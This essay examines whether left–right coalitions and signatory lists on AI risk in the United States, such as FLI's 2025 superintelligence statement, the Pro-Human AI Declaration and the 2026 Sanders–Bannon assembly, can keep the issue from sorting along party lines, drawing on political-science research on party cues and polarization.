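# Left–right coalitions and signatory lists as a way to keep AI risk from becoming a partisan issue

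## How issues become partisan and what mixed coalitions are meant to prevent

A cross-ideological coalition consists of people or groups from opposed political camps who publicly back the same demand. In the United States, campaigners who fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause harm, from engineered pathogens to systems that escape human control, have put together several since 2023. Some were built around signed statements, such as the 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence (AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks). Others brought political opponents together at events. In September 2026, Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. According to Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington*,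 both called for urgent legislation to slow the technology down.

Campaigns recruit supporters from both the left and the right in the hope that AI risk will not become identified with one party, as abortion and gun control largely have. Policy on a partisan issue tends to advance while the party that supports it governs and to stall or reverse when that party loses. Whether a list of signatories can prevent this depends on how issues become partisan.

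### Disagreement, sorting and dislike

People can disagree bitterly about an issue without dividing along party lines. The political scientist Morris Fiorina gives two American examples in *Once More Unto the Breach* (2024). From the late 1950s to the early 1970s, the Democratic Party contained both the voters most opposed to further civil rights advances and those most in favor, with Republicans in between. In the late 1960s, the protesters against the Vietnam War and the blue-collar "hardhats" who beat them up were also mostly Democrats.

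Partisan sorting is the process by which opinions on an issue come to line up with party membership. It can happen while the country as a whole does not change its mind. Take some invented numbers: 60% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans favor a licensing rule for the most powerful AI systems. Two years later, after a noisy argument, the figures are 75% and 45%. If the two parties are the same size, average support is still 60%, and a pollster who published only the national total would report that nothing had happened. The party gap, which is the share of Democrats holding a view minus the share of Republicans holding it, has meanwhile gone from zero to 30 percentage points. (A negative gap means that Republicans hold the view more often.)

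Something similar happened with abortion. By Fiorina's account, the average Democrat and the average Republican differed little on it until the early 1990s, when two Supreme Court rulings put it back in dispute. The parties' supporters then moved in opposite directions, and the shifts largely cancelled out in the national figures. Ideology in general followed the same pattern. In 1980 the Democratic Party had as many self-described conservatives as liberals. Its liberals now outnumber its conservatives five to one, though the mix of liberals, moderates and conservatives in the whole electorate has barely changed. Other political scientists think the public has also become more extreme, citing a decline in the number of moderates. On either view, the supporters of the two parties have moved apart.

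Affective polarization is the difference between how warmly people feel towards their own party and how warmly they feel towards the other. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) explains the usual measure. Survey respondents rate each party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and researchers subtract the rating of the other party from that of the respondent's own. The average difference rose from about 23 degrees in 1978 to about 41 in 2016, mainly because people grew colder towards the other party. This can happen without new disagreement over policy. Mason (2015) describes a country whose people agree on a good deal but are still bitterly divided, because their political identities have aligned and so feel stronger.

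A Republican who thinks better of Democrats after seeing Sanders and Bannon together has become less polarized in feeling but may hold the same view of AI as before.

### The steps by which an issue sorts

An issue becomes prominent before it becomes partisan. Most people have no firm position on most policies, and party loyalty has little effect on their views while few have heard of the question. But prominence alone does not make an issue partisan. In February 2026 nearly every American state had a proposal to regulate AI, and KIOS's *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states* (2026) found Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, and Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, sounding much alike, with both wanting limits on minors' use of companion chatbots. They went ahead even though Trump had signed an executive order meant to stop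 states from regulating AI on their own.

Next, leaders take different sides, as was visibly happening in Washington by September 2026. Trump called AI's supposed risks a "hoax"; Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, warned against hasty regulation; Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer, who lead the Democrats in the House and the Senate, asked for urgent action. Each of these statements is a party cue, a signal of where a party or its leaders stand that voters use to form their own views. Cues save voters effort, since someone with no time to study model evaluations can still notice that the politicians she trusts support them.

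News coverage then carries the cues to people who do not follow Congress. It also portrays the nation as split. *Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes* (2017) found that coverage of a polarized electorate makes people see the electorate as more polarized and dislike the other party more, but also leads them to moderate their own positions. If that is right, issues become partisan through reports of who stands where, while stories about a divided nation mostly increase dislike of the other party.

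Finally, voters adopt their side's view. This is hard to show because leaders also follow voters, so agreement between the two proves little about who influenced whom. Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021), in *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, addressed part of this problem by surveying the same Danish citizens five times around when their own party suddenly reversed its position on two major welfare issues. They found that citizens' opinions changed with their party's.

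Voters follow party cues to varying degrees, and not blindly. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) reports two large experiments in which giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) covers 24 issues and 48 persuasive messages. Cues from Trump or Joe Biden often swayed their own partisans more than the arguments did, but there was no sign that a contrary cue made people less open to the arguments. Occasionally people change party to fit their opinion instead. Fiorina cites a study in which abortion was the only issue of the modern period to have that effect.

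The last step is also uneven, because officials, donors and activists sort earlier and more completely than ordinary voters. A split in Congress can therefore come years before a comparable split in the polls. Some voters never sort at all. For example, about a quarter of Republicans still say that abortion should always be the woman's choice.

An issue can go through this sequence without naturally belonging to either party. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) assigned 4,581 people to separate groups. In some groups, participants could see which way earlier Democrats and Republicans had leaned before answering. Party divisions were much larger in those groups than in the groups without that information. Which party took which side was partly luck, so a position that Republicans adopted and Democrats opposed in one group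 could be adopted by Democrats and opposed by Republicans in another. An online experiment leaves out interest groups, donors and everything else that ties a party to a position, but this one suggests why campaigners care so much about who speaks first.

### What a mixed coalition adds

A counter-partisan endorsement is support for a position from someone whose party people expect to oppose it. For example, Trump spoke favorably about the COVID-19 vaccine, which many of his voters distrusted. In *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, Larsen, Ryan and colleagues edited his remarks into a 27-second advertisement to test whether they would get people vaccinated. Such an endorsement should be informative because it is surprising. A listener learns little from hearing a Democrat praise regulation, but if a conservative Republican praises it, she has to look for an explanation other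 than party.

Bannon appearing on a stage with Sanders can affect voters differently depending on their party. Republicans get a cue from their own side that worrying about AI is acceptable, while Democrats see an opponent unexpectedly agreeing with Sanders. But if the parties have not yet taken positions, nobody expects either man to oppose the demand, so his support is not counter-partisan. It is an early cue, and the hope is that voters will take it as a sign that both sides agree before anyone gives them a different one.

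*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of unexpected agreement. In the study, 1,983 American adults discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. After talking to an agreeing member of the other party, people's affective polarization was about 5 points lower than after talking to an agreeing member of their own, from a starting average of 47.5. They also thought the other party stood closer to them on the issue. Their own positions did not change, and both effects had faded by a follow-up at least four weeks later. A short chat with software is very different from a rally, but the result suggests that people can feel friendlier toward the other party without changing what they want.

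### Four forms of coalition and what they cost

A person who takes part in a coalition can lose almost nothing or can lose a career. The order here, from smallest loss to largest, is a judgment and is not based on measurements of what participants have lost.

A signatory list, the published names under a joint statement, is the easiest kind of coalition to join. The statement is usually short and general, so a signer can agree with it while disagreeing with every other signer about what the law should say. The main burden is having to explain the decision to friends. A list is also flawed as evidence because it leaves out everyone who declined to sign.

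Sharing a stage is politically riskier than signing a statement, because it produces photographs. In the week of the Pro-Human Assembly, Trump called proponents of a slowdown "treasonists", which gives some idea of the risk to a Republican facing a primary. Bannon, who holds no elected office, doesn't face that risk.

Paired sponsorship, in which a Democrat and a Republican put their names to the same bill, commits both to particular rules. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, are the most regular pair on AI. One of their bills would make developers give the Energy Department detailed information about their most advanced models before release. Hawley's GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, had eight Democratic and four Republican cosponsors in April, according to Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate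 AI* (2026).

Sponsors of a bipartisan bill have to make concessions, and they can also face opposition from their own party. Brad Carson, a co-founder of the pro-regulation group Public First Action, told reporters he expected supporters of a federal law to compromise on how easily the government could shut down an errant model, and on whether a bill should cover only catastrophic dangers or also liability and children's chatbots. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that a leading House Democrat undercut a bipartisan draft in June 2026, and described a party divided between compromise and sweeping regulation.

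A recorded vote is the riskiest way for a legislator to show support. It attaches her name to a final text, under pressure from party leaders, and an opponent can quote it for the rest of her career. Sponsoring a bill is safer when everyone knows that the leadership will not bring it to the floor. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that on September 15, 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill. Votes also show who refused, which signatory lists do not. Recorded votes showed how deep the agreement between parties went in 1964, when 27 Republican senators joined northern Democrats to break the southern Democrats' filibuster of the civil rights bill, and in 1981, when 48 House Democrats voted for Ronald Reagan's tax cuts.

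### What "preventing partisan sorting" would mean

Coverage from the same weeks in September 2026 differed on how partisan the AI debate was. The Business Times' *Why Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon are agreeing on AI* treated their joint appearance as a sign that the debate no longer divided neatly by party. Republic World's *Tech Leaders Urge AI Oversight As Washington Divides On Regulation* presented Hawley and Bannon as exceptions to a partisan divide. A single pairing is consistent with both readings, so it cannot show which is correct.

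The claim can be tested if it means that the party gap is closer to zero with the coalition than it would have been without it. Suppose the gap on some AI rule grows from zero to 20 points after a mixed coalition campaigns for the rule. If the gap would otherwise have grown to 30 points, the coalition still prevented a third of the sorting. Or suppose the gap stays at 5 points. If it would have stayed there anyway, the coalition did not reduce it.

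Overall support does not show whether an issue has become partisan. A statement with 70% support might have 70% in each party, or 90% in one and 50% in the other. Support can also rise while the gap between the parties stays the same. In ten experiments on COVID-19 messages with 85,191 respondents, Baxter-King and colleagues (2025) found that information, when it had any effect, moved Democrats and Republicans in the same direction by similar amounts. A campaign might be content with that result, but it would have persuaded people without preventing them from sorting by party. Nor is a gap of zero a success if both parties have come to reject the proposal.

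The hard part is that nobody can observe how large the partisan gap on an issue would have been without a mixed coalition. Comparing issues that have such coalitions with issues that lack them can't show whether the coalitions work, because they are easiest to assemble where the parties have not yet split. Mixed lists and small gaps would then go together even if the lists did nothing. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing at random who sees an endorsement, but the setting is artificial. Following the same people through a sudden change of party position, as Slothuus and Bisgaard did, is more realistic but is possible only when a party makes such a change.

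Comparisons between countries are weaker evidence. In Aarhus BSS's *When parties change their position, voters follow*, Slothuus credits broad agreement among the Danish parties with helping to keep the public divide over coronavirus measures smaller than in the United States. That is plausible, but Denmark differs from the United States in many other ways. The agreement was also among the parties themselves, which is much more than a coalition of willing individuals can offer.

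Any such test also has to specify which question people are asked. According to Reason, Republican-written AI bills in Congress tend to target the development of the underlying models, while Democratic ones tend to target individuals who misuse them. Supporters of both kinds of bill can tell a pollster that they want AI regulated, so the partisan gap on that question could be close to zero even if the gap on any actual bill was wide.

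## Left–right statements and events on AI risk, 2023 to 2026

The best-known early statements on AI risk relied on scientists and company executives, whose party politics hardly mattered. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has worked on large-scale risks from new technology since 2014, held a conference in 2017 that produced 23 principles for AI research. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk endorsed them (Nguyen, *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, 2026).

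In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, according to the newspaper Dawn, and no major AI company complied. O'Brien reported in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (2025) that Musk, the most prominent signer, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time. Two months after the letter, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics.

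The Center, a research and advocacy nonprofit, wrote that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took the most severe risks seriously. Without it, everyone in a field may worry privately but keep quiet, each thinking the others would find the worry odd. A published list shows them all that others share it. FLI used almost the same words about its own list in 2025, but by then it was recruiting well beyond the field. "In the past, it's mostly been the nerds versus the nerds," its president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, told O'Brien.

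### The Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025

On October 22, 2025, FLI published a 30-word statement calling for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The statement does not specify who would decide whether either condition had been met, or what law would enforce the prohibition.

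This could be read in different ways. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, wrote that the proposal was not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The Center for AI Safety called it a moratorium in its newsletter, and most headlines called it a ban.

FLI stressed the range of signers in its publicity. The names below come from O'Brien and from Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the version of the announcement on FLI's website.

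| Camp | Prominent signatories |
|---|---|
| Right-wing media | Steve Bannon; Glenn Beck, founder of Blaze Media |
| Democratic foreign policy | Susan Rice, national security adviser to Barack Obama |
| Military | Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama |
| Religion | Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, evangelical leaders; Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI |
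| AI research | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell |
| Business | Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple; Richard Branson, founder of Virgin |
| Celebrities | Prince Harry and Meghan, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex; the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt |

This pairing of left and right is narrower than it looks. Rice, the best-known Democrat, comes from the party's foreign-policy establishment rather than its left wing. Bannon and Beck are broadcasters. FLI also counted seven former members of Congress, from both parties, but named no sitting members in its announcements.

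The Republican names were still the more surprising ones. In the weeks before the launch, one senior White House official had dismissed the idea of existential risk from AI and another had accused an Anthropic executive of "fear-mongering", according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. By signing, Bannon contradicted an administration he usually supports, and so did Moore, one of Trump's earliest evangelical backers. Their signatures were therefore counter-partisan endorsements, whereas Rice would be expected to oppose the administration anyway.

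Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, counted more than 1,000 people on the list when it opened. By that evening the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was advertising more than 15,000, and at the end of the month FLI's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* put the total at about 65,000. FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence* showed 71,390 names in late July 2026, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. About nine in ten of the signatures therefore came in the first ten days. None of these totals is broken down by party, so the claim of political breadth depends on the famous signatories.

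Little is public about how FLI recruited them. O'Brien described the inclusion of Bannon and Beck as an attempt to appeal to Trump's Make America Great Again movement, and neither man responded to CNA's request for comment for *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*. Tegmark told O'Brien that he had written to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers but expected none of them to sign, because competition left them feeling unable to stop. He hoped the list would stigmatize the race until the government stepped in.

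None of those chief executives was among the signers FLI announced, although some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did sign. Tegmark, not the executives, gave the explanation for their absence. Others in the industry and in government gave different reasons for opposing FLI. According to CNA, they think the fears are unwarranted and that pauses would hold back innovation and growth. According to Dawn, prominent people in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse the institute of "doomerism" that would help China.

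FLI released a poll of American adults alongside the statement. Only 5% supported the unregulated development of advanced AI, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until it is safe and controllable. Transformer broke the 64% down into 30% who said superhuman AI should never be developed and 34% who would accept it once someone had confirmed it could be controlled. The 30% oppose development that the statement allows in principle.

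Tegmark's summary was that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", a figure he seems to have reached by subtracting the 5% from 100, which counts everyone without an opinion as an opponent. The announcement also gave no results by party, a strange omission for a campaign that emphasized Bannon and Rice so heavily. FLI's newsletter that month cited another poll, about oversight of AI companies, which is a much milder demand than prohibition. Nearly 70% of voters, and 70% of Republicans, called such oversight extremely or very important.

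ControlAI, a London campaign group, asks sitting British MPs and peers to back binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. By December 2025, more than 100 had done so, from Labour, the Conservatives and other parties. Unlike the Americans in FLI's publicity, these signers can vote on a bill. Several British and European parliamentarians also signed FLI's statement, but they received far less attention than the Duke of Sussex.

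### New Orleans and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

FLI's next project included the organized left, which had been largely missing from the 2025 publicity. Nguyen reports that about 90 people met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans in early January 2026 without knowing who else was coming. They included conservative academics, church leaders, union representatives, broadcasters from the Trump movement, and people who had drafted Sanders to run for president. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or who was there.

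The participants who spoke to Nguyen said Tegmark had invited them. One was Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show *War Room*, who had also attended an earlier trial meeting in Manhattan. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, did not attend the New Orleans meeting but helped draft the text after months of conversations with Tegmark.

Agreement came faster than Allen expected, and even the least popular item won approval from 94% of those present. However, FLI had chosen the attendees, and Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, describes the meeting as ratifying a text written at several earlier workshops, so the figure is less impressive than it sounds. It does show that the groups could stay in the meeting and finish a document, which Nguyen's account suggests the organizers had not taken for granted.

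FLI invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, called this "a very deliberate design choice" because, she said, companies' size and money let their view take over at other conferences. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, pointed out that people who had endorsed the 2017 principles now ran corporations that were racing one another. The exclusion probably also made agreement easier, because a teachers' union and a conservative family institute can both object to a company that sells chatbots to children, even though they have little else in common.

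The result, published on March 4, was the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose 33 principles, grouped under five headings, go far beyond superintelligence. The signers want clear labels on AI systems, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives responsible for certain serious harms. Because the declaration is so broad, each group has something of its own to support, and a union official or a bereaved parent can endorse it without having a view on whether AI will escape human control. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that these new allies did not necessarily share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears, though FLI's head of communications told the paper that Bannon, Beck, Sanders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader were "fighting for the same thing".

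Bannon, Beck, Rice and Nader endorsed the declaration as individuals. Its main novelty was the organizations that signed, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Progressive Democrats of America, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. An organization answers to its members, so its signature is a stronger commitment than a celebrity's, if the list names the right organization. FLI at first gave The Verge, Nguyen's publication, information that listed the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. The signatory was actually the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body, and The Verge printed a correction.

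Some signers had reservations. The Project Liberty Institute, a technology-policy nonprofit, attached a note that the provisions on liability and competition would "need elaboration" before they could become policy. Those are two of the subjects on which conservatives and progressives would be expected to disagree. The list has also gained many entries with no obvious political weight. The copy published with the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) lists well over 200 organizations, including a travel website, a Norwegian secondary school and an entry named "Self", and it counts the French Center for AI Safety twice.

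That poll, of 1,004 likely voters in February 2026, did report results by 2024 presidential vote. Respondents chose between two visions of AI, and 80% preferred the one in which humans stay in charge and companies answer for harm. The figure was 89% among Kamala Harris voters and 73% among Trump voters, a difference of 16 points. FLI concluded that AI policy "need not be a partisan issue", and the large majorities on both sides give that conclusion some support.

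The wording favored this outcome, however. The winning vision combined human control with protection for children, privacy and an end to concentrated power, while the losing one was to avoid heavy rules and let markets decide. Neither option included a drawback, such as slower medical research or a Chinese lead. Another question in the same poll is closer to what campaigners want from Congress. In response, 69% agreed that superintelligence should be prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely, and 9% disagreed. FLI's summary does not break down those answers by candidate.

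### Sanders and Bannon on the same stage

Sitting politicians took part in significant numbers only at the Pro-Human Assembly, an all-day event that FLI held in a Washington ballroom on September 15, 2026. Nearly 300 people attended, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Scripps News listed Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Republican Representative Chip Roy of Texas and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal among the speakers. Weingarten and the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco also spoke. The program also included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic over safety concerns, and parents whose children had killed themselves after talking to chatbots.

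Bannon took the stage right after Sanders and praised him for "a great job of summarizing the risk". He acknowledged that the two had "quite different" opinions of the president but said they were trying to rise above partisanship (Shepard and Birnbaum, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*, 2026). Both attacked the concentration of power among technology billionaires.

Not everyone on the program wanted to keep party politics out of it. Weingarten told *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) she hoped that "the Democratic politicians" would give safety the same weight as innovation and turn the election in their favor by doing so. In the same article, Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, said she hoped both parties would treat the issue as central. If Democrats campaigned successfully on AI safety, as Weingarten hoped, the party gap that the assembly was supposed to keep small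 might well grow.

### Where the participants part

In his speech, Sanders promised a law. He wanted Congress to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until safety rules were in place. He also wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Chinese president Xi Jinping to pause development in both countries (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). Bannon thought legislation would take too long because the technology is so complicated, and said, "This is going to have to be executive action."

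Bannon and Sanders differed even more sharply over China. Bannon wants to stop the United States and China from exchanging chips, technology and knowledge, and to remove all Chinese nationals from American laboratories. A president could hardly do this while asking Beijing to agree to a joint pause. Each man's remedy also depends on someone the other distrusts. Bannon's depends on Trump, who had dismissed the danger the day before and whose ignorance of the subject Sanders had just called "truly embarrassing".

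They also disagreed about the AI companies, some of whose leaders had called for a slower pace the previous weekend. Sanders welcomed the pledges from Anthropic and OpenAI as a start, but not enough. Bannon argued that the companies wanted to use the crisis to build "a moat, a cartel", and to keep the profits while leaving the public with the risk. He has a point, since rules that only the richest firms can afford to follow would protect those firms from competitors. But the argument also counts against federal licensing, and the Sanders bill relies on a form of licensing.

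Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled that bill on September 23. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, require federal approval before companies could deploy advanced systems, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill's ban is permanent, whereas the 2025 statement would lift its prohibition once scientists and the public were satisfied, so a signatory of the statement could consistently oppose the bill.

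The endorsements released with the bill came from experts and employees of AI companies. *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, published by Common Dreams, reported that the sponsors said the bill should be a top legislative priority for Democrats if the party won back Congress. They were proposing it for one party's agenda only eight days after the joint appearance with Bannon. The most prominent left–right pairing on AI thus produced no common demand more specific than that Washington should act soon. This does not prove that the assembly failed, since Sanders had planned the bill beforehand and Bannon never claimed to support it.

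Three signatories of the Pro-Human AI Declaration (Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) have since gone to court. In November 2026 they and a fourth advocacy group asked a California judge to stop five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, from developing and releasing new models, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI*. A lawsuit doesn't require action by Congress or Trump, so it avoids the choice that divided Sanders and Bannon.

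### One institute behind the lists

FLI organized the 2023 pause letter, the 2025 statement, the New Orleans meeting and the assembly. It also commissioned the polls and planned to spend up to $8 million on an advertising campaign for the same cause in five states. One objection is that the lists may show how many people Tegmark can persuade to sign, rather than that two political camps have reached the same conclusion separately.

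FLI is one of the organizations listed on the declaration, and at least six of its people, including Tegmark and Aguirre, are among the individual endorsers. Aguirre also co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a later alliance of more than 50 organizations. Even the news coverage is not entirely independent of FLI, since Transformer disclosed that FLI donates to its publisher. After the midterm elections, an FLI official, Kleinman (2026), announced in *Statement* that "the pro-human movement is winning".

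Javorsky accepted part of the objection when she spoke to Nguyen. She said that civil society groups in a room can easily think they are representative, and that "you have to actually validate those with real people", which was the purpose of the February poll. Weingarten answered that her union had written its own guardrails for AI in schools and had been on "parallel tracks" with FLI without knowing it. Allen thought that no amount of money or social engineering could manufacture a movement, and that a declaration could at most inspire one.

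Weingarten's answer is the strongest of these. A poll can show that voters like the principles, but not that the left and the right would have come together without FLI, or that they would stay together if it stopped paying for their meetings. Her union has acted on its own by making an agreement with Microsoft to keep students' data out of AI training. That is good evidence that the union's concern is real, but weaker evidence for a coalition, because the union did not need conservatives to get the agreement.

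Other organizers still rely mainly on signers' expertise. The day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, the Center for AI Safety released the MisAnthropic Statement, which accuses the company of racing toward superintelligence and lobbying for self-serving regulation. The lobbying charge resembles Bannon's complaint about a cartel. Yet *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter, mentions the Nobel Prizes, Turing Awards and Fields Medals among the more than 1,000 signers but not their politics.

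## The case for visible left–right pairings

Supporters of left–right pairings believe that most of the public already agrees with them. According to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre opened the New Orleans meeting by telling participants that 95% of both Democrats and Republicans want AI regulated. If that is roughly right, the coalition's main task is to keep party leaders from splitting an existing majority.

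Max Tegmark presents the breadth of the coalition as an achievement in itself. He told Dawn that it was striking at a time of deep polarization, and that "such a broad coalition" had never before endorsed a clear alternative to the AI companies' plans. Cirrone (2026) reported in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* that Tegmark made a similar case to a conservative audience after the Washington assembly and asked for an "FDA for AI", a reference to the federal agency that regulates food and drugs. Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Sanders told the assembly that regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue but "as American as apple pie".

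Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, founded Public First Action with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. In Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), Carson promised politicians that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards".

None of this explains how a mixed pair would change a voter's mind or a legislator's vote. It might do so in at least four ways. An unexpected endorser could be more informative than an expected one, a trusted name could make people feel free to agree, the pairing could stop either party from claiming or dismissing the cause, and legislators could defend their votes by pointing to the pair. Each needs a different kind of signatory, and for some, a pair is no better than one person.

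### The value of an unexpected endorser

Bayes' rule is a formula for how much new evidence should change a belief. Suppose a voter thinks a proposed AI rule has a 50% chance of being good. She has no time to read it, but she knows who signed in support and what those people usually sign. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose a liberal signs 90% of good rules and 60% of bad ones. Out of 100 good rules and 100 bad ones, he would sign 150, of which 90 are good, so his name should raise the voter's estimate that a rule is good to 60%. A conservative who dislikes regulation signs only 50% of good rules and 10% of bad ones. Of the 60 rules she would sign, 50 are good, so her name raises the estimate to 83%.

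| Who signs | Good rules signed, of 100 | Bad rules signed, of 100 | Chance that a signed rule is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| Conservative | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| Both, independently | 45 | 6 | 88% |
| Conservative known as a critic of AI | 50 | 40 | 56% |
| Liberal and known critic, independently | 45 | 24 | 65% |

Most of the gain comes from the conservative's name. Adding the liberal's raises the estimate by only five points, which is a surprisingly weak argument for a pair. If the conservative is a known critic of AI who signs 40% of bad rules, the pair raises the voter's estimate to only 65%, barely higher than with the liberal alone.

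In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), Randall Calvert showed that someone who leans one way can rationally prefer an adviser who leans the same way, because a recommendation against that adviser's bias is the one most likely to change her decision. Suppose a skeptical voter gives the rule a 30% chance of being good and will support it only above 50%. If the liberal signs, her estimate rises to 39%, and if he refuses, it falls to 10%. She opposes the rule either way, so his advice is useless to her. If the conservative signs, her estimate rises to 68% and she supports the rule.

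Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins argued in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998) that a listener should believe a speaker only if she thinks he knows something she doesn't and has a reason to be truthful. That reason can be shared interests, a penalty for lying, a good chance that someone will check, or a sacrifice the speaker would make only if he meant what he said. A signature requires little sacrifice, so it does poorly on the last of these.

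Celebrity signatories may not meet the knowledge requirement. A broadcaster who cannot tell a good AI rule from a bad one will sign both equally often, so his signature is no evidence that a rule is good, however surprising it is. FLI's lists put such people alongside scientists like Geoffrey Hinton, who do have the knowledge. But a conservative who distrusts the scientists will be persuaded only if he believes the broadcaster chose the right ones to listen to.

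Steve Bannon is the most famous conservative signatory and probably what the table calls a known critic. Salon (2025) covered his warnings of an AI apocalypse in June 2025, four months before he signed the Statement on Superintelligence. By the time of the assembly, he had been warning his own audience for about a year, according to Scripps News. His signature went against the administration but was consistent with his own record, so a regular listener to his show should learn little from it. Someone who knows him only as Trump's former strategist may treat him as the table's conservative who signs 10% of bad rules, and so read more into the signature than it justifies.

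NonZero Newsletter interpreted his signature as the start of a split in Trump's movement that could hurt Vice President JD Vance. A voter who agrees can explain why he signed without appealing to the statement's merits, so his signature should change her opinion less.

Andrew Day looks like a better example of an unexpected endorser, because he concedes the point to his opponents in the title of his article in *The American Conservative*, *The Left Is Right About AI* (Day, 2026). Regular readers may not have been very surprised, though, because ten days earlier the magazine had published *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (Nicastro, 2026), which called the need for a political response to AI increasingly urgent.

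Recruitment makes the problem worse, because the conservatives who are easiest to recruit are the ones who already agree. Suppose an organizer asks ten conservatives like the one in the example, each of whom decides independently, and publishes a name if at least one says yes. She would get a signature for nearly every good rule, but also for about 65% of bad ones. A voter who knew about all ten requests should be only 61% confident that the rule is good, but one who saw the list and not the refusals would be 83% confident.

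The 88% for the pair also assumes that the two people decide independently. Before the assembly, Sanders's spokesperson said that he and Bannon were not coordinating and did not wish to share a stage, according to Il Foglio's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon join forces against the “tech oligarchs”* (2026). That is some evidence of independence, but both men then spoke at an event run by the same institute. If a persuasive organizer could get both people to sign one rule in ten regardless of its merits, the 88% would fall to 77%.

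If endorsements persuade by conveying information, they should have the largest effect on people who expected the endorser to be opposed. An equal effect on those who already knew his views would suggest that people were responding to his fame or his party. The effect should also weaken as the coalition grows, since the twentieth Republican to sign is less surprising than the first.

### Permission to agree

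A trusted name can help even if it isn't evidence of a rule's quality. A Republican may already be worried about AI but keep quiet because he thinks of it as a left-wing concern. When someone he admires voices the same worry, he can agree without feeling that he has changed sides. Carson made the general point in Roll Call's *Brad Carson’s latest role puts him in the fight over AI* (2026), where he said that politicians have to convince people that they are "fundamentally like them". He was talking about the Democratic Party's troubles in places like Oklahoma, but the point applies here too.

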